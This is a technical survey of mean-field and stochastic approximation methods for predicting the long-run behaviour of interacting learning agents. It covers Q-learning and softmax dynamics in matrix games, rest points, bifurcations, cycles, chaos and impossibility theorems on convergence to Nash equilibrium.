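# Predicting where interacting learning agents end up with mean-field and stochastic approximation methods

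## From a learning rule to a prediction: the basic ideas

Mean-field and stochastic approximation methods use the average movement of a random process to work out where it goes. Researchers apply them to groups of learning agents to predict what two or more programs will be doing after a long time if they interact repeatedly and each adjusts its behaviour based on its own rewards. Examples include pricing software on shopping platforms and bidding software in online auctions. Prediction is harder for a group than for a single program in a fixed environment, because each program's best action depends on what the others do, and the others are also learning, partly in response to that program.

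Simulation gives some answers, but each run is one random history under one choice of parameters, and it is hard to know whether a longer run would have ended elsewhere. We can instead replace the random history with an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which gives how fast each quantity changes based on the current values of all of them. We can then solve the ODE, draw its trajectories and sort starting points by where they lead. Inferring what the programs will do from the ODE's solutions is the delicate part.

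### Games, and a program that learns to play them

A game has players, a list of strategies for each player, and payoffs. A strategy profile is a choice of one strategy for each player, and it determines every player's payoff. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, use a version with money. Alice and Bob each hold two dollars, and each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the two split it equally no matter who paid in. Paying in counts as cooperating and keeping the money as defecting. With g = 1.8 the payoffs are these, Alice's first:

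| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Alice cooperates** | 3.6, 3.6 | 1.8, 3.8 |
| **Alice defects** | 3.8, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice earns 0.2 more by defecting (2 − g in general), and the same is true for Bob. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although each would earn 1.6 more if both cooperated.

Anyone who can read the table can work this out. A learning program typically has no table, only a record of what it did and what it earned. Q-learning, one of the oldest and most widely used methods of reinforcement learning, stores one number Q(a) for each action a, an estimate of what that action is worth in the long run. After playing a and receiving reward r, the program updates that number:

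Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r + γ max Q − Q(a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, or step size, which sets how far one observation moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, is the weight on future rewards, and the largest current estimate, max Q, stands in for those rewards. If γ = 0, α = 0.05 and Alice's estimate for cooperating is 3.0, a reward of 3.6 moves it to 3.03. An important feature of this rule is that the estimates for actions she did not play stay the same.

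The program also needs a rule for choosing. Always taking the action with the highest estimate is a poor one, because an unlucky early reward can put the program off a good action for ever. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the program takes the action it currently rates highest with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all its actions. With two actions and ε = 0.1 it plays its favourite 95% of the time. The softmax rule (also called Boltzmann or logit choice) makes the probability depend on the size of the estimates:

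P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ), with the sum over all actions b

The parameter τ is the temperature. Bournez and Cohen note in *Stochastic Learning of Equilibria in Games* that the rule approaches pure best response as the temperature goes to zero and uniform choice as it goes to infinity. Suppose Alice's estimates are 3.8 for defecting and 3.6 for cooperating. She defects with probability 0.88 at τ = 0.1 and 0.55 at τ = 1. An epsilon-greedy Alice with ε = 0.1 defects with probability 0.95, and would do so even if the gap were a thousandth of a cent. Her behaviour jumps when the two estimates cross, whereas a softmax learner's changes smoothly. The jump complicates the mathematics because the standard theorems assume smoothness.

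A Q-learner that keeps exploring converges on the best response to an opponent who never changes. The proof requires a fixed opponent, and there is no general guarantee of convergence when the opponent also learns. Banchio and Mantegazza describe Q-learning in a game as misspecified because Alice's estimates depend only on her own action, while her payoff also depends on Bob's action, which she does not observe.

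### Drift plus noise

The way forward is to split each update into its average and the rest:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (expected change + noise)

In symbols, let x(n) be the list of all estimates of all agents after n rounds. For Alice and Bob in the prisoner's dilemma that is four numbers. Then

x(n+1) = x(n) + α(n+1) [ F(x(n)) + U(n+1) ]

F(x) is the expected change when the estimates are at x, averaged over all the agents' random choices and rewards. U is the remainder, so it averages to zero given the past. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced recursions of this form in 1951 for a different purpose, finding the point where F(x) = 0 when F can only be measured with error. The form is named after them.

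Without U, the recursion is Euler's method, the simplest way to solve the differential equation dx/dt = F(x) on a computer, with α as the time step. That observation is the whole idea of the ODE method. For Q-learning the equation reads

dQ(a)/dt = P(a) [ expected reward from a + γ max Q − Q(a) ]

with one unit of time standing for 1/α rounds. The factor P(a) comes from the fact that only the action just played gets an update. The expected reward from a depends on the other agents' choice probabilities, hence on their estimates, and this is where the equations of the different agents hook into one another. A point where every right-hand side is zero is a rest point.

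The noise can be ignored when the step α is small. Suppose Bob flips a fair coin each round and Alice, with γ = 0, always cooperates. She gets 3.6 or 1.8, which is 2.7 on average with noise of plus or minus 0.9. If her estimate starts at 1.7 and α = 0.1, ten rounds raise it by 0.65 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.19. With α = 0.01, a hundred rounds raise it by 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.06. With α = 0.0001, ten thousand rounds also raise it by 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.006. Over one unit of time, which is 1/α rounds, the drift hardly depends on α, while the noise shrinks in proportion to the square root of α because independent errors partly cancel.

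In a real game Bob's coin would change its bias as he learns. But if both learning rates are small, neither player's estimates move far in a few hundred rounds, so behaviour is nearly constant for long enough that the averaging works. (With epsilon-greedy choice this fails when two estimates are nearly equal, since a tiny movement can then flip the favourite.)

### Two theorems, one for shrinking steps and one for constant steps

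Suppose first that the learning rate falls over time. It must fall slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity, Σ α(n) = ∞, because otherwise the estimates could stall too early. It must also fall fast enough for the noise to average out. If the noise has bounded variance, Σ α(n)² < ∞ suffices, and α(n) = 1/n meets both conditions. If the estimates stay bounded and F is well behaved, the set of points that the process keeps returning to is, with probability one, an internally chain transitive set of the ODE. Michel Benaïm proved this, in part with Morris Hirsch, and the standard account is his *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (1999).

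A closed and bounded set A is internally chain transitive if, for any two points x and y in A, any distance δ > 0, however small, and any time T, however long, one can get from within δ of x to within δ of y by alternately following the ODE inside A and making small jumps, finitely many times. Each stretch along the ODE must last at least T, and each jump can be no longer than δ. A single rest point qualifies, as do a closed cycle and a ring of rest points with trajectories leading from each to the next. A line running from an unstable rest point to a stable one does not, because no sequence of tiny jumps leads back from the stable end.

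So the theorem narrows the possible long-run outcomes but does not determine which one occurs. Ruling out an unstable rest point takes a further argument, which Robin Pemantle gave in 1990 for noise that keeps pushing in the unstable directions. The original theorem also does not cover epsilon-greedy choice and other rules with jumps. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin (2005), in *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions*, extended it to equations where F gives a set of possible directions at each point instead of a single one, which is the natural way to treat the places where behaviour jumps.

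Many applications keep the learning rate constant, for the sensible reason that a program with α(n) = 1/n hardly reacts to anything after a million rounds. The relevant result then comes from Kurtz, in *Solutions of ordinary differential equations as limits of pure jump markov processes*, which dates from 1970. Write x^α(t) for the agents' estimates after t/α rounds and x(t) for the ODE solution from the same start. For every time span T and every distance δ,

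Prob( max over t ≤ T of |x^α(t) − x(t)| > δ ) → 0 as α → 0

The lecture notes *Convergence of Feller Processes* list the conditions: the average speed of the process stays finite, large jumps become negligible, the expected rate of change converges to F, and F is Lipschitz (its values at two points differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them). Banchio and Mantegazza apply the theorem to a large family of learning algorithms by letting a random clock trigger the rounds of the game. They speed up the clock by a factor of n, divide every update by n, and let n grow. Their version of the theorem holds as long as the trajectory stays where the learning rule is Lipschitz, so they treat ties between estimates separately for epsilon-greedy learners.

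One fixes T before α shrinks. For a given α, the theorem gives no assurance about what happens after T, and the general error bounds deteriorate fast. In Bournez and Cohen's bound the gap between process and ODE grows like exp(Λt), where Λ measures how sharply F can vary. With Λ = 1, ten units of time multiply the initial error by about 22,000, and at α = 0.01 ten units are only a thousand rounds. (Bournez and Cohen put α itself in front of the exponential. In the coin example the noise is of order √α, so the exponential seems the safer part of the bound to rely on.)

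This is a worst case. Near a stable outcome the error is smaller, because the drift keeps correcting old errors. Ianni's *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Throught Reinforcement* finds that fast convergence of the deterministic dynamics is enough to control the approximation error over any stretch of time, and that this condition always holds close to a strict Nash equilibrium, where each player would lose by deviating. Even there, a learner with a constant step size never fully settles. In the coin example with α = 0.01, Alice's estimate keeps fluctuating around 2.7, typically 0.06 away.

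### A ball in a landscape with two valleys

A heavily damped ball rolling over a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them illustrates what can go wrong after T. The ball's position stands for the agents' estimates. It rolls downhill and stops at the floor of whichever valley it started in. Each valley floor is an attractor, a state that nearby trajectories approach and stay close to. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the ball rolls to that floor. The top of the ridge is also a rest point, but the slightest push sends the ball off it.

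If the ground shakes gently, the ball jitters around its valley floor for a long time, but eventually a run of shoves in the same direction carries it over the ridge. Each valley is a metastable state, meaning that the ball stays there for a long time before noise carries it away. Kurtz's theorem covers the time before the crossing. Over the very long run, the important quantity is each valley's occupation time, the fraction of time the ball spends there. This depends on how hard it is to leave one valley compared with the other. A valley with a wide basin attracts the ball from many starting points but may still be the easier one to leave.

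Benaïm and Weibull (2000), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, quantify this for finite populations. In their model, each player role has a population of N individuals, and at each step one individual, drawn at random, may switch strategy. A switch changes a population share by 1/N, so 1/N corresponds to the constant learning rate. Over a fixed time span, the probability that any share strays further than d from the ODE solution is at most 2m·exp(−c·d²·N) for large N, where m is the number of independent population shares and c is a constant that depends on the game, the dynamics and the time span. Once the process is near an attractor, it stays there for a time that grows exponentially with N. For example, if the typical stay were exp(kN) for some constant k and lasted a thousand units of time at N = 100, it would last a million at N = 200.

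Benaïm and Weibull also give an example in which the ODE is accurate for a long time but eventually fails. Suppose people change strategy only by imitating someone in their own population, so a strategy that has died out never returns. The ODE may have an attractor at which several strategies coexist. But if everyone who uses a strategy might also drop it, then in any finite population chance eventually eliminates all strategies but one, with probability one, and the process never leaves the state it reaches. Benaïm and Weibull add that in large populations this may take so long that it has little practical relevance, which seems right for a million individuals but much less so for ten.

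Learning agents can stay near a state for a long time even if it is not stable, because trajectories can pass very slowly through some regions. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) report metastability and transient cooperation in a deterministic model of softmax learners, which has no noise to push them out of a stable state's basin of attraction.

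The picture is also misleading in a deeper way, because most games have no landscape. For a landscape to exist in the strict sense, F must point down the slope of a single height function, which requires any two estimates to influence each other's drift equally. In matching pennies, for example, Alice wins if two coins show the same side and Bob wins if they differ. Starting from heads-heads, Bob gains by switching to tails, then Alice gains by switching to tails, then Bob gains by switching back to heads, and then Alice gains by doing the same. No height function can decrease with every one of these switches, because they lead back to heads-heads.

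The exceptions are potential games, in which a single function of the players' strategies changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever player switches. The prisoner's dilemma is one, with a height that drops by 0.2 for each player who defects. But this height depends on actions, whereas Alice's and Bob's Q-learning updates four estimates, and the ODE for those estimates need not run downhill. As Benaïm and colleagues point out, engineers who used the ODE method could mostly assume that the ODE followed the slope of a cost function; models of learning in games often have more complicated dynamics. Their attractors can be cycles or strange attractors, which are irregular sets on which trajectories never repeat. Basins and metastable states still make sense without a landscape, but there is no ridge height, so large deviations theory replaces it with a measure of how unlikely the noise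 is to push the system out of a basin.

### Three limits

Researchers use "the limit" for at least three different operations, and results from one need not carry over to another.

| Quantity sent to its limit | What one obtains | Question one can answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate → 0, with the agents fixed | The ODE limit: an equation for these agents' estimates | Where does average learning carry these agents from this starting point? |
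| Number of agents → ∞, with the learning rule fixed | The mean-field limit: an equation for population shares, or for the distribution of estimates | What fraction of the population does what at a given time? |
| Exploration or mistake rate → 0, usually after time has gone to infinity | The stochastically stable states, which keep positive long-run probability | Which of several stable outcomes does the process occupy in the very long run? |

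In Benaïm and Weibull's model, a larger population means smaller steps, but in general population size and step size are separate. Two Q-learners with tiny learning rates each follow a predictable path, even without a large population. A million Q-learners with α = 0.1 have noisy individual estimates, because each reacts strongly to its latest reward, yet the share of the population that cooperates can be almost perfectly predictable. The right equation for them describes the distribution of estimates across the population, for which a single average estimate can be a poor substitute.

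The third limit concerns rare events, and the result depends on the order in which the limits are taken. If we fix the time span and take the mistake rate to zero, the process stays in the valley where it began. If we first let time run to infinity and then make mistakes rarer, the process crosses between valleys infinitely often and usually spends nearly all its time in one of them. Benaïm and Weibull contrast their approach with Glenn Ellison's, which kept the population size fixed and took the mutation rate to zero, whereas they keep individual behaviour fixed and let the population grow. Both approaches can select a single long-run outcome, but I see no general reason why it should be the same one.

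 Nothing in the two constructions forces it to be the same one.

For Q-learners, the exploration rate ε also affects how quickly estimates of lower-rated actions change. With two actions, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the values in Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, Alice tries the action she currently rates lower about once in 20 rounds. She needs about 20 tries to replace roughly two thirds of her old estimate, which takes about 400 rounds. At ε = 0.001 it takes about 40,000 rounds, and at ε = 0 the old estimate never changes. Rarer exploration therefore reduces mistakes but also leaves estimates of neglected actions out of date, and a prediction for small ε depends on whether α or ε is smaller.

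Actual programs use finite learning rates, populations and exploration rates, and two rules with the same limit can behave differently at those values. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compare discrete-time models of biological selection, imitation between pairs, and an online learning algorithm that reweights its actions exponentially. All three have the same ODE limit, but when steps are not small they can behave drastically differently, even in symmetric two-player games with two actions. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that mean-field approximations capture overall trends but can differ from what individual agents do, and they prefer to analyse the noisy trajectories directly. Doing so gives up the closed-form predictions,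 so it is more practical to derive the prediction and then check it by simulation at the relevant learning rates and population sizes.

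## Softmax learners in small matrix games: rest points, cycles and chaos

The ODE for two Q-learners with two actions each has four variables, one for each Q-value estimate. If both agents use the softmax rule, one further assumption gives an equation in the choice probabilities alone. This equation has only two variables, so its trajectories can be plotted in the plane, and much of the theory of softmax learners in games is based on it. It gives the correct rest points for Q-learning, but can incorrectly predict whether the learners converge to them.

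### From estimates to choice probabilities

The smaller equation extends the replicator equation from population biology, in which a type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed in 1997 that Cross learning, a simple reinforcement rule, follows the replicator equation when its steps are small. Karl Tuyls and colleagues derived a version for softmax Q-learning in 2003. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2002) derives nearly the same equations for agents whose memories of past rewards decay.

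The derivation starts from the estimates. Let r(a) be the expected reward from action a, given what the other agents currently do, and x(a) the probability of choosing a. Set γ = 0 and assume that the agent updates every estimate in every round, including those for actions it did not play. The ODE for the estimates is then

dQ(a)/dt = r(a) − Q(a)

Differentiating the softmax formula shows that an action gains probability when its estimate rises faster than average:

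(dx(a)/dt) / x(a) = (1/τ) [ dQ(a)/dt − Σ x(b) dQ(b)/dt ]

The softmax formula also lets us read the estimates off the probabilities, because Q(a) = τ ln x(a) + c, with the same c for every action. We substitute both expressions, c cancels, and what remains is

(dx(a)/dt) / x(a) = (1/τ) [ r(a) − r̄ ] − [ ln x(a) − Σ x(b) ln x(b) ]

where r̄ is the average reward Σ x(b) r(b). A positive discount factor would add the same amount to every estimate, so under this assumption it cancels too.

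The first bracket is the replicator term, which raises the probability of actions that earn more than average. The second pulls towards uniform play. It comes from the entropy of the agent's choices, −Σ x(b) ln x(b), which measures randomness and is largest when all actions are equally likely. If an agent plays one action 90% of the time and another 10%, the entropy term alone makes the probability of the rare action grow at a rate of 1.98 per unit of time and that of the common one shrink at a rate of 0.22. The two terms balance if the common action earns 2.2τ more than the rare one.

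At a rest point with all probabilities positive, r(a) − τ ln x(a) is the same for all actions, which gives

x(a) = exp(r(a)/τ) / Σ exp(r(b)/τ)

for every agent at once. This is a logit equilibrium, also known as a quantal response equilibrium. Each agent responds to the others' actual behaviour, but through the softmax rule instead of by always choosing the best action. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma with g = 1.8, defecting always earns 0.2 more, so the only logit equilibrium has each player cooperating with probability 0.12 at τ = 0.1 and 0.45 at τ = 1. Logit equilibria generally differ from Nash equilibria as long as τ is positive. In a Nash equilibrium where players mix, each is indifferent between the actions used, whereas an indifferent softmax player mixes evenly.

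Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, interpret the equation as plain replicator dynamics in a modified game, where each player receives the usual payoff plus τ times the entropy of their own choices. If the original game is a potential game, so is the modified one. Provided that the agents update all their estimates, the modified game's potential rises along every trajectory until they reach a connected set of logit equilibria, even if their exploration rates differ.

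### A matching game and its critical temperature

Consider two players who each choose A or B and receive 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If the partner plays A with probability y, then A earns y and B earns 1 − y, a gap of 2y − 1. Writing β = 1/τ for payoff sensitivity, a player at rest chooses A with probability

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2y − 1)))

The partner's condition is the same with x and y exchanged. A player's probability of choosing A rises with the partner's, so x and y must be equal. If x were larger than y, x would be the response to the smaller probability and would therefore have to be smaller than y, which is a contradiction. So we can set y = x and solve x = 1/(1 + exp(−β(2x − 1))).

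Mixing evenly, x = 1/2, is always a solution. The right-hand side is an S-shaped curve with slope β/2 at that point. For β ≤ 2, the curve crosses the diagonal only there. For larger β, it is steeper than the diagonal at x = 1/2, so it crosses the diagonal again on each side.

| Payoff sensitivity β | Temperature τ | Probability of A at the stable rest points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
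| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.07 and 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.02 and 0.98 |

If both players lean slightly toward the same action near x = 1/2, that lean grows at rate β/2 − 1, so the middle rest point loses its stability at β = 2, exactly when the other two appear. For larger β, the players settle on A if their initial probabilities of A add up to more than 1 and on B if they add up to less. In *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) classify all games of this size and identify β = 2 in the matching game as a cusp, where two boundaries between the regions with one and three rest points meet.

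In this symmetric game the two conventions branch off from even mixing, so behaviour changes quickly but continuously as the temperature falls. A jump requires unequal payoffs. If matching on A pays 1.5 and matching on B still pays 1, then at τ = 0.36 there is a stable rest point at which both players choose B about 85% of the time. By τ = 0.37 it has merged with the unstable rest point and both have vanished, which is called a saddle-node bifurcation. The players then drift to A, which they end up choosing 98% of the time. If the temperature later returns to 0.36 or falls to zero, they stay with A. Two pairs of learners can therefore have the same exploration rate but opposite conventions, because one pair explored slightly more in the past.

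The switch helped these players, but a similar switch can leave players worse off. If choosing B while the partner chooses A gave a payoff of 0.9 instead of 0, B would earn 0.95 on average against a partner who mixes evenly, and A only 0.75. A period of heavy exploration would then move a pair from A, where each gets 1.5, to B, where each gets 1. As the temperature falls from a high value, learners follow the rest point that begins at even mixing. This leads them to the better reply to an evenly mixing partner, even if the other convention has a higher payoff.

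Leonardos and Piliouras prove that for any number M, however large, there are potential games and positive-measure sets of starting points from which temporary exploration multiplies every agent's eventual payoff by at least M, and others from which it divides every payoff by at least M. They also prove that in any game an agent's regret (the payoff lost relative to the best fixed choice in hindsight) stays below a constant once payoffs include the entropy bonus. An agent can meet this guarantee while stuck in the worse convention, since a player who deviates alone does badly.

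Unequal exploration rates can also create rest points that correspond to no Nash equilibrium of the game. Kianercy and Galstyan describe games with a single Nash equilibrium where learning has three rest points over an intermediate range of temperatures. The two extra rest points disappear when both agents explore very little or very much, and they never arise when the agents have the same temperature.

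### Updating only the action played

The derivation above dropped the factor P(a), which belongs there because ordinary Q-learning updates only the action just played. Kianercy and Galstyan acknowledge this in a footnote and mention the remedy of dividing each update by the probability of the action. Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls had turned this remedy into an algorithm called frequency-adjusted Q-learning in 2010, after noticing that ordinary Q-learning did not behave as the equation predicted. The equation also works for agents that keep their behaviour fixed over a long batch of rounds and then learn from the averages, and the agreement is good when batches last about 1,000 to 10,000 rounds.

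Goll and colleagues corrected the equation without changing the algorithm. Their test case is a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. The learning rate is 0.01, the temperature 1 and the discount factor 0.8, with initial estimates centred on zero. According to the smaller equation, both agents' probabilities of cooperating reach 0.227, the logit equilibrium, within a few hundred rounds.

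The actual algorithm instead ended up oscillating. In a run where the agents initially cooperated with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, they appeared to settle on mutual cooperation for about two million rounds. Then cooperation collapsed, and after another long phase, in which one agent almost always defected, the probabilities began to oscillate and did not stop. A run that started from 0.5 and 0.48 skipped the cooperative phase and began to oscillate after about 70,000 rounds.

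To build their corrected model, Goll and colleagues replace each random update with its expected value:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α P(a) [ r(a) + γ max Q − Q(a) ]

This is the Q-learning ODE in discrete time, with P(a) restored. It must track all four estimates, because the probabilities alone no longer determine how the probabilities change. It reproduces the long cooperative phase, the collapse and the oscillation, but not the exact timing of any one run, which depends on chance.

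Cooperation lasts so long because the agents rarely defect, and each defection raises the estimate for defecting only slightly. While both agents cooperate, each agent's estimate for cooperating climbs towards 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Suppose the estimate for defecting, which has had only a few updates, is 3. The softmax rule then picks defection with probability of about e⁻¹², or six times in a million rounds. The update target for a defection against a cooperator is 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, but with a learning rate of 0.01 the estimate rises by only 0.14. Each defection makes the next one come a little sooner, and the waits add up to a little over a million rounds, the same order of magnitude as in the simulation. During this time the agents' behaviour looks constant, and only the rising estimate for defecting shows that they have not settled.

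This explanation depends on low initial estimates. When Goll and colleagues started the estimates around 25, the highest value the rewards could produce, the cooperative phase did not occur. With such high starting values, trying an action lowers its estimate, which makes the agent switch back to the other action, so both estimates stay up to date.

The oscillation has a related cause. When one agent almost always defects, its estimate for cooperating is out of date and too low, and the estimate recovers slowly. Once it has recovered, the agent cooperates more, which raises the partner's rewards. Because the partner mostly defects, its estimate for defecting rises first, and its cooperation drops to nearly zero. This lowers what the first agent can earn, and the two swap roles. At temperature 1, Goll and colleagues find that the rest point is stable up to a discount factor of about 0.75.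 Above that, even a tiny difference between the agents leads to a stable cycle. Identical agents would still reach the rest point in the deterministic model, but real learners receive different random histories and do not stay identical.

The rest point is at 0.227 in both models, because the discount factor raises both estimates equally at rest. The smaller equation therefore locates the logit equilibria of ordinary Q-learning correctly, but it can give the wrong stability and the wrong timescale. In the matching game, it also gives the right stability threshold. Both actions have probability 1/2 at x = 1/2, so the factor P(a) only halves the speed at which a lean towards A or B grows or shrinks, and equal mixing still becomes unstable at β = 2.

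### Circling and chaos

Coordination games and the prisoner's dilemma are both potential games. When players' interests conflict, dynamics driven by the replicator term alone may never settle. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) lists earlier results for play without exploration: convergence in potential games, cycles in zero-sum games and chaos in several other classes.

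In matching pennies, let x and y be the probabilities that Alice and Bob show heads, and let the winner receive 1 from the loser. Without the entropy term, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant, so the trajectories are closed loops around x = y = 1/2. Kianercy and Galstyan show that with any amount of exploration, the entropy term makes every region of the state space shrink over time when measured in log-odds, the logarithms of x/(1 − x) and y/(1 − y). The area inside a closed loop would stay constant, so no closed loops can exist. Since the game has only one interior rest point, all interior trajectories converge to it.

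The learners may take a long time to settle. Near even mixing, each turn around the centre multiplies their distance from it by e^(−2πτ), which is 0.53 at τ = 0.1 and 0.94 at τ = 0.01. Kianercy and Galstyan suspect that an earlier study mistook such a slow spiral for a cycle.

The inward spiral also requires a small learning rate. For two agents that update both estimates with expected rewards, each step multiplies small deviations by a factor whose square is (1 − α)² + (α/τ)², so the deviations shrink only if α < 2τ²/(1 + τ²). At τ = 0.1 the limit is just under 0.02, and with a larger learning rate the agents spiral outwards even though the ODE spirals inwards. Galstyan (2009), in *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi-Agent Learning*, met the same constraint in simulations of games with a continuum of actions. The results generally agreed with the theory if he chose the learning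 rate carefully, and a larger β required a smaller rate.

Large learning steps can produce chaos as well as cycles. A smooth ODE in two variables cannot be chaotic, because its trajectories would have to cross, but *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports that learning may be chaotic even with two players and two actions. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* studies two equally large groups of agents, one of which learns three times as fast as the other. Play settles if both learning rates are low and becomes unstable or chaotic as they increase at this fixed ratio.

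With three actions, chaos can occur without large steps, because two players have four free probabilities between them. Sato and Crutchfield studied rock-paper-scissors with a win worth 1, a loss worth −1, and a tie reward that can differ between the players. If ties pay the first player 0.5 and the second −0.5, the game is zero-sum. With perfect memory, which corresponds to no exploration, some starting points lead to regular motion and others to chaos. In the chaotic case, two trajectories that start almost together separate exponentially, so a tiny error in the starting point eventually makes the forecast useless. The time average of a trajectory that keeps all probabilities away from zero is still the Nash equilibrium of one third for each action, even though the players never reach it.

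Forgetting, which acts as exploration here, does not always make play settle. With a memory decay of 0.01 per step and the first player's tie reward still at 0.5, Sato and Crutchfield found a stable cycle when the second player's tie reward was 0.025 and a chaotic attractor when it was −0.365. A sizeable fraction of tie rewards from −1 to 1 produced chaos, though the players did reach the Nash equilibrium in some nearly zero-sum cases. The entropy term shrinks volumes both in this game and in matching pennies. In the two dimensions of matching pennies, this rules out cycles, but in the four dimensions of this game, a shrinking volume can still stretch in one direction while it contracts in the others.

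In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) drew games at random to test whether rock-paper-scissors with odd tie rewards is a special case. Each of two players has 50 moves, so the state has 98 dimensions. The payoffs come from a normal distribution with correlation Γ between what the two players receive, where Γ = −1 makes the game zero-sum and Γ = 0 makes the payoffs unrelated. In each step, a player multiplies the estimate Q for each move by 1 − λ, adds that move's current expected payoff, and chooses moves with probabilities proportional to exp(kQ). Rescaling the estimates turns this into the familiar rule with learning rate λ and temperature λ/k, so for a given k, a long memory (small λ) amounts to a low temperature.

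With k = 0.01, learning usually converged when Γ was near −1 and memory was short. When Γ was near 0 and memory was long, it usually ended in a cycle or chaos. The highest-dimensional attractors appeared at Γ of about −0.6 and very long memory, and Galla and Farmer say they do not know why. They also calculated the boundary between the stable and unstable regions in the limit of infinitely many moves. In continuous time, this boundary depends only on the ratio λ/k for a given Γ, and it roughly matches the simulations. Some runs moved irregularly for a long time and then suddenly settled at a rest point, so even a long simulation can lead to the wrong classification of a game.

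*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extends the approach and finds that complicated dynamics become more likely as the number of players grows. The form of the dynamics depends on Γ. Competitive games tend to produce cycles or chaos, while games with positively correlated payoffs have many rest points, so, as in the matching game, we have to predict which one the learners reach.

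Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are inherently unlearnable: if an attractor has very many dimensions, no player could collect enough data to forecast the opponent, whatever the learning algorithm. Their simulations support this only indirectly, because they tested one family of rules. A game of practical interest may also be atypical of a random ensemble, as a potential game certainly is. The simulated players update all 50 moves at every step, as if they knew what each would have earned. In the most irregular runs, the probability of a move fell as low as 10⁻⁷² before it surged again. A learner that updates only the move it plays would never revise its estimate for such a move, so ordinary Q-learning could not follow that trajectory. Q-learning might still be chaotic in some other way, and the prisoner's dilemma results suggest using the corrected equation to find out.

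### Two impossibility theorems

A very broad class of learning rules shares softmax learning's failure to always find a Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) prove in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no smooth uncoupled differential equation guarantees stable convergence to Nash equilibrium in all games, even among games with a single equilibrium. A dynamic is uncoupled if the change in each player's strategy depends on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Nearly every learning rule of practical interest satisfies this condition.

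One of their proofs uses three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1, and a player who succeeds gets a payoff of 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, all three play each action with probability 1/2. A slight change in player 3's payoffs moves player 1's equilibrium probability from 1/2 to a nearby value p and leaves the others at 1/2. A dynamic that always finds the equilibrium must be at rest at this point in the altered game. But player 1 cannot see player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also be at rest at that point in the original game.

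This holds for every p close to 1/2. So near the equilibrium of the original game, player 1's drift does not depend on player 1's own probability, and by the same reasoning the other two players' drifts do not depend on theirs. The matrix that describes small deviations therefore has zeros on its diagonal. Its growth rates (eigenvalues) add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is zero, so they cannot all be negative, and stability would require that they were.

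Softmax learners avoid the contradiction because their rest points need not be exact Nash equilibria. In log-odds coordinates, the entropy term puts −1 in each diagonal entry of the Jacobian. In the three-player game this makes even mixing stable if τ is above 1/4, but in the altered games the learners settle away from the Nash equilibrium. Below 1/4 they do not settle unless they start from exactly the right initial conditions.

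The theorem does not rule out all convergence. Hart and Mas-Colell point to uncoupled dynamics that converge in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games. Other uncoupled dynamics always reach the set of correlated equilibria, a weaker notion that allows the players' choices to be statistically dependent. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that players who experiment at random and recall the last two periods can reach a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1 in any game that has one. Such procedures amount to a search, however, and the 2003 paper notes that the only general convergence results then known were for variants of exhaustive search.

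Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the condition that players ignore each other's payoffs. They require only that the dynamics be deterministic and continuous and that every Nash equilibrium be a rest point. They define convergence to mean that some continuous function decreases along every trajectory outside the set of equilibria and is constant on each connected piece of that set. They give a game with two players and three actions each in which no dynamics meeting these requirements converge.

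The equilibria of this game form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of strategies. If the required function existed, the flow would continuously shrink the whole space into a thin tube around the loop. No such function exists, because a continuous flow of this kind cannot turn a space without a hole into a tube that has one.

The theorem depends heavily on how convergence is defined. Milionis and colleagues discuss a flow on a disk in which every interior point moves straight up until it approaches the edge, which consists entirely of rest points. Each trajectory converges to a rest point, yet the flow does not meet their definition of convergence, because tiny jumps along the edge can carry the state back down to where it began. The theorem therefore rules out convergence that is robust to small disturbances, but it does not show that individual trajectories must fail to converge.

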